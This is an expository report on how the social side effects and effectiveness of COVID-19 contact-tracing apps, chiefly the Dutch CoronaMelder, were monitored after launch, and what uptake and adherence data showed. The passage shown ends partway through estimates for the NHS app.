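# Monitoring a technology's social side effects after launch: contact-tracing apps and what they teach about AI

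## What did contact-tracing apps do, and which side effects were feared?

A contact-tracing app is a phone app that warns people who were near someone later found to have COVID-19. Governments began building such apps in the spring of 2020, and by July at least 80 systems were in use or in development worldwide (Sharon, 2020, *Blind-sided by privacy?*). The apps automated part of manual contact tracing, an old public health practice in which a health worker interviews an infected person, lists their recent close contacts, and phones them to tell them to stay home or get tested. Health services had used the method against syphilis, measles, HIV and Ebola.

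COVID-19 strained manual contact tracing. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), the design paper for one of the first privacy-focused systems, pointed out that interviews need many trained staff and miss some contacts, since nobody can name the strangers who sat nearby on a train. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) studied 40 pairs of people in which one had very probably infected the other, and combined the result with a model of how infectious people are on each day of the illness. It estimated that between a third and a half of transmissions came from people who did not yet have symptoms, and concluded that manual tracing was too slow for such a virus and that a phone app could do a week of tracing work in an instant.

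They also gave a formula for how well this could work. The success rate of tracing equals the square of the proportion of people using the app, multiplied by the probability that the app detects an infectious contact, multiplied by the fall in infectiousness after a warning. The proportion is squared because both people in an encounter need the app. If half the population runs it, both people have it in only a quarter of encounters; if a fifth does, both have it in 4 percent. This assumes that users and non-users mix at random, and groups of friends who all install the app would do better. Success therefore depended heavily on uptake, meaning the share of a population that actually runs the technology rather than the number of downloads.

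### One warning, step by step

One such app was CoronaMelder, which the Dutch health ministry released in October 2020. It used exposure notification, a method Apple and Google built into their phones. Phones exchange random codes by Bluetooth, and the matching is done on the phone. Suppose two strangers, Anna and Bram, sit near each other on a train. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains that each phone generates a new random key every day and derives codes from it, which it broadcasts and replaces every 10 to 20 minutes. Each phone stores the codes it receives from the other, but neither records a name or a place.

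Some days later Bram tests positive. *An Epidemiological Model for contact tracing with the Dutch CoronaMelder App* (Boncz, 2021) describes the next steps. An employee of the GGD, the municipal health service, phones Bram for the ordinary tracing interview and asks whether he uses the app. If he does, he can read out a code from its screen, and the employee enters it into the system with the date his symptoms began. Bram then presses a button, and his phone uploads its recent daily keys to a ministry server. The server keeps and publishes only the keys from the days when he was probably infectious, starting two days before his symptoms. It publishes nothing without the employee's approval, so a prankster cannot trigger alerts.

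Anna's phone downloads the published keys several times a day, works out which codes they would have produced, and compares these with the codes in its memory. If it finds a match, the app checks whether the signal was strong enough to suggest a distance of under 1.5 metres, and whether it lasted long enough. Boncz gives the minimum time as ten minutes, other researchers as fifteen. Signal strength is a rough guide to distance, because it varies with how people hold their phones. Anna then sees a warning with the date of the encounter and advice, which at first was to quarantine until ten days after that date. From 1 December 2020 she could also book a test for the fifth day and end her quarantine if it was negative.

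In Boncz's model, the app warns contacts only one day sooner than manual tracers do. An infected person typically notices symptoms after five days and arranges a test two days later. The app's warning reaches contacts on day nine, and manual tracers reach them on day ten. The gain is small mainly because the infected person has to wait for a phone call before sharing their keys. *The Dutch COVID-19 Notification App* (van Gend, van 't Klooster and colleagues, 2022) reported that from October 2021, a year after launch, users could approve the upload of their keys themselves on a health service website.

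They also described a drawback of the design. The app collected so little data that researchers could get hardly anything from it except counts, such as the number of warnings sent in a period. Researchers had to find out in other ways who received the warnings and what those people then did.

### Where the contact data sat

CoronaMelder was a decentralised app. Several governments first wanted a centralised one. The two designs differ mostly in what an infected person's phone uploads. The comparison below follows Troncoso and colleagues, who favoured the decentralised design and describe the centralised one as critics.

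| | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | The server, which sends them to the phones | Each phone |
| What an infected person uploads | Codes received from other phones | Keys to the codes that the person's own phone sent |
| Where matching happens | On the server | On every other user's phone |
| What the server's operator can work out | Who was near whom, and who is now at risk | Which random codes came from people who tested positive |

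Supporters of the centralised design argued that the data would help epidemiologists and health authorities. Critics replied that every upload adds an infected person's contacts to a growing map of who meets whom, and that someone with other partial maps could use them to identify the people in it. Troncoso and colleagues conceded that the decentralised design makes it easier for a technically skilled user to work out which encounter set off a warning, and so who was ill. Some apps mixed the two designs. Singapore's TraceTogether kept the contact log on the phone until the user tested positive and gave the health ministry access to it. The ministry could then identify the people in the log, because users had registered with a phone number and a government identity number.

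Many apps added a feature that let visitors check in to a café or other venue by scanning a printed QR code at the door. If a visitor later tested positive and reported it in the app, the app warned everyone who had scanned the same code.

Apple and Google did much to settle the dispute over storage. Their software runs nearly all smartphones, and their exposure notification system gave apps wider access to Bluetooth than ordinary apps had. Google's (2020) terms of 4 May limited the system to apps from public health authorities, normally one per country. The apps needed users' consent and could not ask for location, and nobody could use them for law enforcement or to punish people, for instance by policing quarantine. Two further clauses ruled out a central contact database by barring apps from collecting the codes that a phone had received from others and from using the service to link specific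 individuals. Apple also restricted the system to health departments and required voluntary use without location data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Apple & Google Update Terms for COVID-19 Apps*.

A government could still build a centralised app without the system, but such apps worked badly on both companies' phones. The companies refused to make the technical changes that would have helped, citing privacy. The United Kingdom and Germany began with centralised designs and gave them up. *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that 15 of the 25 countries for which it had evidence used a decentralised design, though not all had chosen it for privacy reasons. Many privacy experts applauded the companies, but Sharon thought these experts had overlooked the fact that two unelected firms were now shaping public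 health policy in dozens of countries.

### What people feared before launch

On 7 April 2020 the Dutch health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that the cabinet was considering a tracing app and a second app for reporting symptoms. When a journalist asked whether use would be compulsory, he did not rule it out. Six days later some sixty scientists and other experts from law, medicine, computer science, ethics and the behavioural sciences sent the government an open letter, *COVID-19 tracking- en tracingapp en gezondheidsapp* (Muller, Helberger and colleagues, 2020). Helberger told the Dutch parliament in *Statement Covid App Expertsronde TK* (2020) that by 22 April more than 180 people had signed, and that academics in Belgium, Germany and Switzerland had sent similar letters.

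The signatories worried first that the app might make the epidemic worse. If it was unreliable, people would go back to work or to the park believing it would warn them in time. Researchers use the term risk compensation for people taking more risks because they feel protected. In Univers' *CoronaMelder research* (2021), Nynke van der Laan, who later helped evaluate CoronaMelder, called this the biggest concern, though by then her team had found little sign of it. The letter also warned that people whom the app linked to the virus might face stigma and discrimination, as might nurses and doctors, who were near patients all day.

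Another feared side effect was pressure to use the apps. The signatories opposed compulsory use, and added that even a formally voluntary app can be hard to refuse, for instance when a venue admits only people who have it. This pressure is called de facto coercion, and it can come from an employer, a school or a shop as easily as from the state. The signatories wanted no penalties for people who declined and no financial rewards for people who accepted.

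Making the apps compulsory would also have kept anyone without a compatible, charged phone from going out. The fear of pressure therefore overlapped with the fear of exclusion, that people would miss out on a technology or its benefits for lack of a device, skill, money or language. Sharon cited an estimate that 1.5 billion people still used basic phones without the Bluetooth chip that many of the apps needed. They tended to be older or poorer, and so were among the people most at risk from the virus.

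The last large worry was function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one for which it was introduced. The signatories imagined tracing data being used in surveillance, insurance, social benefits, and decisions about hiring and dismissal. Police use was the obvious case, which helps to explain why Google's terms explicitly prohibited it. Critics had in mind the surveillance powers that governments added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many of which outlasted the emergency. In April 2020, scientists from more than 25 countries warned against centralised designs on similar grounds, the South China Morning Post reported.

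The letter's signatories wrote within a week of the announcement, with no design to examine, and argued from principle and from experience abroad. They could not know which of their fears would come true, and the outcome varied by fear and by country. Ferretti and colleagues had weighed the same trade-off and favoured an app, because lives were at stake and a voluntary app could help even with partial uptake. The two positions were still fairly close. Ferretti and colleagues wanted public oversight, equal access, data protection and evaluation from the start. The signatories accepted that technology could contribute and asked the government to look into a decentralised protocol, which CoronaMelder later used.

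### Why a check before launch could not settle it

That choice answered the objection to central storage but not most of the others. Lanzing (2020), in *Contact tracing apps*, showed why by imagining an app that works, is secure, protects privacy, and comes from an independent non-profit developer. She then asked what happens if employers, restaurants or schools admit only people who can use it to show that they are not infected.

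An auditor who examined this app before launch would find nothing wrong. The auditor could read the code, confirm that the phone sends only random codes, and check that the server deletes old keys. All of that would still be true if a manager later asked staff to show their phones at the gate, because the manager would not have changed the software. Google's terms would not help either, since they bound the app's publisher, not the manager. The auditor would have similar trouble with the other concerns. Uptake can't be measured until people have had the chance to install the app. The app's records don't include people without a suitable phone, and they don't distinguish users who gave in to pressure from willing ones. Data that users have handed over can also end up with an organisation that no auditor examined.

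Such questions call for post-deployment monitoring, which means systematically collecting evidence about a technology's use and effects after release and making someone responsible for acting on it. The Dutch signatories' conditions included a system for monitoring the app's consequences for society, with the power to intervene if abuses occurred. They also wanted experts to stay involved for as long as the app was in use. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, used a contact-tracing app to illustrate a related argument. Even if designers build values such as privacy or fairness into a system, they argued, someone has to monitor it throughout its life and redesign it when unintended consequences appear. They were mainly concerned with software that learns, and so drifts from what its designers intended. CoronaMelder did not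 learn, but the behaviour of the people and institutions around it could still change.

Monitoring is a poor remedy for harm that nobody can undo, and Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist of technology who signed the letter, warned in Cursor's *Experimenting with an app in society will have disastrous consequences* that the effects might be irreversible. To address this, the letter asked for a pilot first, an app that the government could withdraw completely, and a real option not to launch at all.

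Few governments seem to have planned the monitoring in detail. A 2023 Ada Lovelace Institute review of 34 countries, which did not include the Netherlands, found that governments had not clearly defined how to measure the social impact of the technologies they had released.

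## Who monitored the apps after launch, and with what instruments?

The Dutch government planned its monitoring before it released CoronaMelder nationwide. Officials drew up a list of indicators for judging success and failure, but the expert groups that reviewed it sent back many differing comments, so the health ministry brought in a team of specialists, according to its memo *Evaluatie CoronaMelder* (2020). Four university researchers formed the core of the team: Wolfgang Ebbers of Rotterdam (who led it), Lotty Hooft of Utrecht, Nynke van der Laan of Tilburg and Esther Metting of Groningen. Their expertise covered epidemiology, behavioural science and how people adopt new technology.

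On 28 August 2020 De Jonge, the health minister, told parliament how he would carry out the continuous evaluation he had announced earlier. In his letter, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2020), he wrote that the results could lead to changes in the app, the health services' procedures or public information, and he promised to keep parliament informed.

By then five regional health services had been testing the app for eleven days. The consultancy Berenschot compared demand for COVID-19 tests in those regions with demand elsewhere. In the week of 20 to 26 August, tests rose by 53.7 percent in the pilot regions and by 29.8 percent in the rest of the country. Only 412 people had said, when booking a test, that the app had warned them, so publicity seemed a likelier cause of the extra demand than the warnings. The ministry could not check this against the number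 of warnings, because it had deliberately designed the app so that nobody could count how many people received one.

### Three questions and six research areas

Ebbers, Hooft and colleagues (2020) began their evaluation plan, *Evaluatieprotocol Effectiviteit CoronaMelder*, with a chain of assumptions. If as many people as possible installed the app and quickly received good advice from it, people would get tested and quarantine sooner, and the virus would spread less. The team drew three questions from this: whether the app achieves its effects, what the government can do if it does not, and when the government can, or must, stop using it.

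The researchers took on the first two questions but not the third, what result would be good enough, which they thought politicians and the public should decide. They offered to prepare the arguments with the organisations involved. This was reasonable, because scientists have no special authority to say how many prevented infections justify an app, but it meant that the evaluation began without any figure that would count as failure.

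The team divided its work into six research areas:

1. Adoption of the app, such as the number of downloads.
2. Use of the app, such as how many infected users shared their keys to warn others.
3. Direct intended effects, such as whether people followed the app's advice.
4. Indirect intended effects, such as a fall in the rate of infection.
5. Unintended effects, such as users becoming careless about other COVID-19 rules.
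6. Characteristics of users that go together with adoption, use and effects.

The team expected to find most ways of improving results in the sixth area. For example, if surveys showed that certain groups had never heard of the app, the government could address those groups separately. If risk compensation looked likely to become widespread, the government could start a publicity campaign.

The areas unevenly covered the side effects that critics had feared. Pressure to use the app fell under unintended effects. Exclusion was covered mainly by the sixth area, since the surveys recorded age, education and income. The model did not include reuse of the data, and none of the later studies was designed to look for it. The government instead prohibited such reuse by law.

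In a motion of 2 September 2020, some members of parliament asked the government to add criteria that would detect adverse effects on manual contact tracing, testing capacity and users' behaviour in time to correct them (Middendorp, 2020, *Motie van het lid Middendorp c.s.*). They also asked for monthly reports on the effects on contact tracing and testing, and for reports as often as possible in the first weeks.

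### The eleven studies

CoronaMelder itself collected almost no data, so the team planned to use three other sources. The app stores and the ministry's server could supply counts. The health services could ask people why they were booking a test, and the team had them add "I received a notification through the app" to the possible answers. Surveys would have to supply the rest. By May 2021 the work had grown into eleven studies, which Ebbers, Hooft and colleagues (2021) brought together in one report, *Evaluatie CoronaMelder*.

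| Study | Method and scale | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelines cohort | Questions added twice to a monthly online survey of over 50,000 people in the northern Netherlands | Opinions and use |
| LISS household panel | Four surveys of one representative group of over 2,000 households | Adoption, response to advice, unintended effects |
| Behavioural unit of RIVM, the national health institute | Survey every six weeks | Beliefs about the app |
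| Interviews | 50 semi-structured interviews | Experiences with warnings, sharing keys and the health services |
| Health staff | Questionnaires to health service staff (three rounds) and general practices (two rounds) | Side effects on their work |
| People who tested positive | Questionnaire emailed in two health service regions, late October to December 2020 | Reasons for testing, response to advice |
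| Literature reviews | Behavioural and epidemiological research from other countries | Context for the Dutch results |
| RIVM model | Simulation of the epidemic | Effect on spread, infections and hospital admissions |
| Health service records | 9.9 million test bookings, September 2020 to April 2021 | The app's contribution beside manual tracing |
| Survey on warnings | Online panel, early 2021 | What people did after a warning |
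| Bluetooth retest | Experiment by the health ministry | Whether signals pass through walls and floors |

The team designed the studies to overlap because each had a weakness that another could partly make up for. They trusted a finding more when several methods supported it.

The LISS panel was the team's best instrument for social effects. It represented the whole population, and it could show whether opinions shifted because it surveyed the same people repeatedly, the last time about five months after launch. But warnings were rare, and by the panel's fourth survey only 46 respondents had ever received one. With so few people, one person's answer changes a result by about two percentage points. To learn how people responded to warnings, the team therefore needed the separate online survey. That survey relied on memory, asking people in late January and early February 2021 about warnings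 going back to October. It also did not distinguish warnings received before 1 December, when people without symptoms could not yet book a test, from later ones.

Interviews could explain the answers users gave in questionnaires. *Grip op de CoronaMelder* (van Gemert Pijnen, Bolman and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews held from November 2020 to the end of January 2021. The researchers asked users what they did after a warning, how the call with the health service went and what got in their way. Fifty interviews can reveal a problem that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but they cannot establish how common it is.

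The team relied largely on self-reports to measure unintended effects. LISS respondents rated a statement that they felt obliged to use the app, and those who agreed were asked whether an employer, a school or the government was obliging them. To look for risk compensation, the researchers asked respondents whether app users could be less strict about other rules, and compared how well users and non-users said they followed those rules. People tend to give answers that make them look responsible, so this method could understate carelessness. Comparing the two groups helps only if both overstate their compliance equally.

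The questionnaires for health staff had smaller samples of 147 health service employees in December 2020, 107 in February 2021 and 79 in March. About half of them had started their jobs after the summer, so they could hardly compare their work with the time before the app. General practices returned 100 questionnaires in the first round and 67 in the second. Samples of this size would probably reveal a widespread burden on staff but could miss a problem confined to a few offices.

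Some gaps came from the app's privacy design. The August 2020 plan listed active users among the figures to collect from the server, but the ministry had a workable estimate only shortly before the May 2021 report. Until then the public figure was the number of downloads, which included people who had later deleted the app. Other gaps came from timing. In late April 2021, after all the surveys had closed, it emerged that apps preinstalled by Google on Android phones could read CoronaMelder's codes. The team could still follow the number of active apps but could not ask people whether they still trusted the system.

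The ministry that released the app also commissioned the evaluation and carried out the Bluetooth experiment itself. However, university researchers designed and ran most of the surveys and interviews and planned to publish the data, and the ministry published weekly figures. For any further round, Ebbers and colleagues recommended at least one more LISS survey to check for pressure on people to use the app, analyses by region and period, and a comparison with other European countries.

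### An advisory committee and a law with an end date

An outside advisory committee on digital support for fighting COVID-19 and two expert task forces, one on technology and one on behaviour, had all recommended continuous evaluation of the Dutch app, and all three commented on the evaluation team's model. The committee's advice did not bind the minister. In its ninth opinion, of 20 August 2020, the committee asked for a law that would make the app temporary, limit the purposes for processing the data, set a firm deadline for deleting it, and prohibit other uses. It also asked for a contact point for reports of misuse, which the health inspectorate then set up. De Jonge wrote to parliament that he had worked the committee's advice into the bill as far as his powers allowed.

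The Dutch data protection authority had also intervened because it wanted the government to delay the national release until the law was in force. The cabinet agreed, and the app, originally due in September, came out on 10 October 2020, the day the law took effect.

According to the explanatory note in Staatsblad (2021), the official gazette, that law would lapse after three months unless the government extended it by decree, each time for at most three months. The government had to lay every draft extension before both houses of parliament for a week, and it could end the law early in the same way. Without an extension, the government would lose the legal basis for the app, so whoever wanted to continue had to justify it. The expiry dates also gave parliament a regular occasion to ask for evidence.

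The government extended the law seven times. In 2021 the advisory committee recommended keeping the app until at least the spring of 2022. The ministry switched it off on 22 April 2022 but extended the law once more, to 10 October, so that, according to Staatsblad (2022), it could restart the app if a more dangerous variant appeared in the autumn. In September 2022 the ministry told parliament that it would not extend the law again (*Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2022).

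### An international list of indicators

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the EU's disease agency, ECDC, published their *Indicator framework to evaluate the public health effectiveness of digital proximity tracing* at the end of June 2021 to give all countries a common way of measuring how well the apps worked. By then, many of the apps were about a year old and the Dutch team had already reported. The framework's developers reviewed 50 articles and consulted experts from national health authorities and universities, including Ebbers, Hooft and Metting.

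The framework aims to measure how many people adopt and use an app, how well it detects contacts at risk, how quickly it warns them compared with manual tracing, and what helps or hinders the app. It gives a formula, a data source and known biases for each indicator, and suggests measuring the indicators of use weekly or fortnightly.

Two of the formulas use the activation codes that health authorities issue to infected people, who enter them in the app to send warnings. Suppose a country records 1,000 positive tests in a week and issues 200 codes, of which users enter 150. Dividing codes issued by positive tests gives 20 percent, an estimate of the share of infected people who have the app. Dividing codes entered by codes issued gives 75 percent, the share of those users who warned others. Both figures make sense only if the authority gives codes to app users alone. If everyone who tests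 positive gets a code, the first figure will be 100 percent, no matter how few people have the app.

Another indicator compares the infection rate among app users with the rate in the whole population. WHO and ECDC warned against interpreting it hastily. A lower rate among users could mean that the app reduces infections, or that the people who install it are at lower risk anyway.

This made the framework more precise than the Dutch plan on the questions it covered, but it covered fewer. It dealt with public health impact, and its four aims did not include pressure on users or reuse of data. WHO and ECDC acknowledged that some people could not use the apps because they lacked a suitable phone, internet access or digital skills, and that this could make the benefits unequal. They advised countries to find out who the users were, mainly to help interpret the other figures. The framework was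 voluntary, and WHO and ECDC called it a menu from which countries could choose.

### Regulators who had to report, or could stop an app

Australia required regular reports on its national app, COVIDSafe, by law. The Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020 took effect in May 2020, about three weeks after the app's release. The privacy commissioner had to publish a report every six months on how the office had used the powers the Act gave it over the app, which included investigating complaints and auditing how agencies handled the data. The health minister had to report separately, also every six months, on how the app was working and whether it was effective.

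The act also required the minister to set an end date once satisfied that the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective. After that date, the government could collect no more data and had to delete what it held. The Dutch researchers had left open the question of when to end an app. The Australian act answered it, but its test depended on the minister's judgement and had no numerical threshold. The government retired the app in August 2022.

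European data protection authorities could do more than report. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, they can order an organisation to stop processing personal data. Norway's first app, Smittestopp, was released in April 2020 and collected GPS locations and Bluetooth contacts, storing both centrally. In June the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, notified the public health institute that it intended to impose a temporary ban.

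The authority based its decision on proportionality, the requirement that an intrusion be no greater than its benefit justifies. The virus was spreading little in Norway and few people were using the app, so the authority doubted that the app could do enough good to justify collecting so much data. It also held that the institute had not shown why it needed location data, and objected that users could not agree to contact tracing without also agreeing to the use of their data for research. The institute disagreed, but within days it stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. The authority confirmed the ban in July, and in December 2020 Norway released a new app based on exposure notification.

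Low uptake disappointed health officials elsewhere, but in Norway it became a legal ground for suspending Smittestopp. The data protection authority could act quickly because the app held so much personal data. Such an authority would have had far less to act on with an app that stored almost none, even if employers were forcing staff to install it or older people could not use it.

### Trackers run from outside

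Journalists and research organisations also monitored the apps, without any official mandate. MIT Technology Review opened its Covid Tracing Tracker in May 2020. It rated each app on whether its use was voluntary, use of the data was limited, the data would be deleted after a time, the app collected only the data it needed, and the project was transparent. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, covered the apps in its reporting on the automated systems that governments introduced during the pandemic.

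The Ada Lovelace Institute started tracking the development, uptake and efficacy of contact-tracing apps around the world in July 2020. It started a second tracker, for vaccine passports, in June 2021. In 2023 it released its collected material as a public database, the COVID-19 Data Explorer.

These trackers allowed comparisons between apps even where governments had published little in common. The institute used the magazine's tracker to establish that 19 of the 50 American states had an app by December 2020. But the trackers' compilers worked mainly from public documents, press reports and what officials chose to disclose. They could record that an app was officially voluntary, but they could not survey users in dozens of countries. The institute observed that efforts to track the technologies had slowed by 2023 as their use declined.

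### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who paid | What it measured | How often | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch evaluation | Health ministry | Adoption, use, intended and unintended effects, user characteristics | Counts weekly; surveys from every six weeks to a few times in all | The minister promised adjustments; no threshold for stopping |
| Dutch temporary law | Dutch state | Nothing itself; it forced a decision on continuing | Every three months | The government, or the law lapsed |
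| WHO and ECDC framework | Health authorities that chose to use it | Use, detection, speed, barriers | Weekly or fortnightly for the indicators of use | Nobody |
| Australian statute | Federal government | Handling of data; operation and effectiveness | Every six months | The health minister had to end an app no longer needed or effective |
| Norwegian regulator | Norwegian state | Whether the data processing was lawful and proportionate | When the authority chose to investigate | The public health institute, under threat of a ban |
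| Outside trackers | The organisations and their funders | Design, rules, uptake | Irregularly | Nobody |

The monitoring arrangements that could force a decision mostly did not collect evidence about social effects. The Norwegian authority could halt an app, but examined only how it handled data. The Dutch researchers asked people whether they felt pressured, but no answer would have automatically led to a change. The Netherlands came closest to combining the two, because the law required a new decision every three months while the evaluation was producing results that could inform it. A later section examines whether the evidence did shape those decisions.

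### How common was planned monitoring?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review of 34 countries gives the widest view. Its researchers gathered evidence during 2022 from academic studies, government documents, news coverage and an open call for submissions, and held a workshop with experts from Europe and the United States. They found that governments had not set clear measures of the apps' effectiveness or social impact. The workshop experts had no shared definition of effectiveness beyond whether an app worked technically.

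The institute partly blamed the speed of the rollout, because governments had released the technologies without considering what evidence they would later need. Evidence was especially lacking on inequality, and for most of the countries the researchers could not clearly establish whether the government had effectively helped people who were less able to use or benefit from the technologies. They recommended that governments set up an evaluation framework from the start, with monitoring specifically for inequality. They cited work by the Digital Global Health and Humanitarianism Lab as a model for studying users. It separates four stages: people download an app, keep it running, report a positive test, and act on a warning. The first three Dutch research areas had covered the same stages.

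The review does not report how many of the 34 governments had defined measures of social impact. It mentions at least one that evaluated its app, Canada, whose health department published an evaluation in June 2022. A government that monitored side effects without publishing the results would have looked to the researchers much like one that did no monitoring. The sample also left out the Netherlands and Norway, so the review cannot show how unusual the Dutch evaluation was. It does show that, in a large and varied group of countries, anyone asking in 2022 what the apps had done to society had to piece the answer together from scattered sources.

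## How many people used the apps, and did use bring benefit?

Until May 2021, CoronaMelder's uptake was measured by downloads, which greatly overstated it. People had downloaded the app 4.9 million times by 23 May, but Ebbers and colleagues estimated that only about 2.9 million copies still contacted the ministry's server. On the other phones, the owner had switched the app off or deleted it. The downloads equal 28 percent of the country's roughly 17.5 million people, and the active apps about 17 percent.

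The gap between downloads and active users then widened. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2022), a written exchange between the upper house of parliament and the health minister, the minister reported 5.86 million downloads and, for April 2022, 2.3 million active users. Asked about the difference, the minister knew of no technical cause. Some people had probably bought a new phone and downloaded the app again, so the total counted them twice. Others had stopped using it. In a survey from late 2021, former users thought the app far less effective than current users did. The download total can only rise, so it could not show people leaving. It also could not show people switching the app back on, as some did when active use rose from 1.9 million in December 2021 to 2.4 million in February 2022.

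England and Wales released the NHS (National Health Service) COVID-19 app on 24 September 2020, and people downloaded it to 21 million phones. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that at least 16.5 million people used it regularly, which was 28 percent of the population and about half of those with a suitable phone. That estimate relied on a daily data packet from each app. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reported that before mid-December 2020 some packets went missing and others arrived twice. After an update fixed this, the count settled at about 13.5 million, so the earlier figure may have been too high.

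Between 71 and 88 percent of active users had Bluetooth contact tracing switched on, and the share tended to fall over the year. When the government required visitors to some venues to leave their details, many people used the app to check in, and active users rose to 18 million in early July 2021. The number with tracing switched on never passed 13.9 million. That summer the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". By late September only 10.6 million people had tracing switched on.

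### From a warning to staying home

Running the app prevents an infection only if the phones register the encounter, the infected person gets tested and shares the result, and the contact receives the warning in time and acts on it. Adherence, the share of people who do what the app advises, matters as much as any technical step.

In the online survey on warnings, only 13 percent of CoronaMelder users had received at least one between October 2020 and early February 2021. Ebbers and colleagues also asked users what they would do if they received a warning or tested positive, and compared the answers with what people in those situations reported doing.

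| Step | Users who said they would | People who said they had |
|---|---|---|
| Share a positive result through the app | 97% | 75.5% |
| Get tested after a warning | 95% if they had symptoms, 78% if not | 41% |
| Stay home after a warning | 97.5% if they had symptoms, 90% if not | 45% always did |

The columns come from different surveys, so they do not compare the same people's intentions and actions, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance in sampling. In the Lifelines cohort, 53 percent of those warned said they had gone into quarantine, and 16 percent had done nothing.

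The 41 percent is a minimum, because it includes warnings from before 1 December, when people without symptoms could not yet book a test. But that rule does not seem to explain the whole gap, because people with symptoms were not significantly more likely to book a test than people without. In interviews, users said they knew the advice but interpreted it in their own way, or thought it pointless, impractical or irrelevant to their situation.

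Some positive results went unshared for reasons unrelated to users' willingness. A user could share a result only during the health service's phone call, and in early 2021 only 77 percent of contact tracers said they always asked about the app, rising to 87 percent by March. Some tracers forgot to ask because they did not have to record the answer.

*The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* also found a gap between approval and use. It surveyed two representative samples before the national app, COVIDSafe, came out and two more afterwards. Most people approved of such technology beforehand, but far fewer used the app. A government that relied on opinion polls would therefore have overestimated use.

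### The arithmetic of low uptake

Low uptake and incomplete adherence multiply to reduce an app's effect. During the winter of 2020 to 2021, about 16 percent of the Dutch population ran CoronaMelder. Take 1,000 encounters in which an infectious person could pass on the virus, and assume that users and non-users mix at random. Both people run the app in 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6 percent of the encounters, or 26 of the 1,000. If 45 percent of the people warned always stay home, the app leads the contact to stay home after about 12 encounters, or 1.2 percent. If only three-quarters of infected users share their result, that number falls to about 9.

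Further losses occur because some infected people never get tested, some warnings arrive after the contact has already infected others, and phones miss some encounters. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, a review of studies from the Western Pacific, describes a trial in which 18 hospital doctors in Singapore carried the TraceTogether app for ten days in May 2020. Checked against medical records, the app identified none of the true contacts (a sensitivity of zero), while electronic tags worn by the same doctors identified 97 percent. The trial was tiny and tested an early app that did not use Apple and Google's system, so it provides little evidence about CoronaMelder, but it shows that an app can miss encounters without its users noticing.

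The calculation is too pessimistic because it counts people who stayed home some of the time as if they had not stayed home at all, and it leaves out families and groups of friends in which everyone has the app.

### The Dutch estimate

RIVM, the national health institute, used a computer model to estimate how much the app reduced the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The modellers simulated thousands of outbreaks, then added testing, manual tracing and the app in that order, each time removing the infections that the new measure would have prevented. For December 2020 to March 2021, Ebbers and colleagues reported that the three together cut R by 12.7 percent. Testing contributed 6.0 percentage points, manual tracing 6.4 and the app 0.3. RIVM estimated that the app prevented more than 15,000 infections and more than 200 hospital admissions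 in those four months.

The modellers added the app last, so they credited it only with infections that testing and manual tracing had not already prevented. This is the right way to measure what the app added, but it gives a smaller number than an estimate that also counts infections the other measures would have prevented. Adding the app last also helps explain why 0.3 percent is lower than the 1.2 percent in the worked example, since some of the people the app warned would have heard from a friend or a contact tracer anyway.

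The modellers assumed that 81 percent of users would get tested, which is between the 41 percent who reported getting tested and the 95 percent who intended to. The model's low figure therefore does not come from a worst-case assumption about users. When the modellers varied their other main assumptions, the app's contribution stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 percent.

Raising uptake would have increased the app's benefit far more than ending the lockdown. RIVM calculated that if users could warn others without waiting for the health service, the app would cut R by 2.0 percent with 30 percent of the population running it, and by 3.5 percent with 40 percent. A third more users would therefore bring three-quarters more benefit. This is almost exactly what Ferretti and colleagues' formula predicts, because the benefit grows with the square of uptake, and 40 squared is 1.78 times 30 squared. Ending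 the lockdown without raising uptake would have increased the app's contribution only from 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

Health service records also suggest that the app made a small contribution. Of 9.85 million test bookings between late September 2020 and mid-April 2021, people attributed 1.5 percent to a warning from the app. The app accounted for about one in ten of the tests that followed either kind of tracing, and for one in twenty of the positive results.

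But the app did reach people whom the health services had missed. Of the people who booked a test after a warning, 77 percent had not yet heard from a contact tracer, and Ebbers and colleagues estimated that more than half never did. Each week, 3 to 5 percent of those who booked because of a warning and had no symptoms turned out to be infected, compared with the 1 percent or less that random testing of the population would have found. So the warnings went to people at higher risk than average. The records cannot show how many infections this prevented, because that depends on what those people would have done without a warning. The researchers called the added value small but noticeable, which seems fair.

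### England and Wales: two methods and a wide range

The British estimates are far larger. Wymant and colleagues studied the NHS app from its launch to the end of December 2020, and used two methods to estimate how many cases it prevented.

They first built a model from the app's own records. Unlike the Dutch ministry, they could estimate how many warnings went out, because each phone asked a central server for permission before showing one. The model multiplied five quantities:

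1. the number of warnings
2. the probability that a warned person was infected
3. the share of that person's onward infections that could still be prevented when the warning arrived
4. how well people kept to quarantine
5. the number of cases in the chain of infections that the person would otherwise have started.

The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, and about 6 percent of the people warned later reported a positive test, so it warned roughly 100,000 infected people. The model's central estimate is 284,000 prevented cases, or nearly three for each infected person warned. Since quarantine prevents only some infections, the chains of infection it stopped must have averaged more than four cases, and many of the prevented cases would have occurred several steps down the chain.

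Quarantine adherence was the hardest figure to estimate. In one set of British surveys, only 11 percent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while another survey found adherence above 80 percent. Wymant and colleagues assumed that 45.5 percent of warned people complied fully and another 31 percent half complied, making quarantine 61 percent effective overall. Varying such assumptions gave estimates of 108,000 to 450,000 prevented cases.

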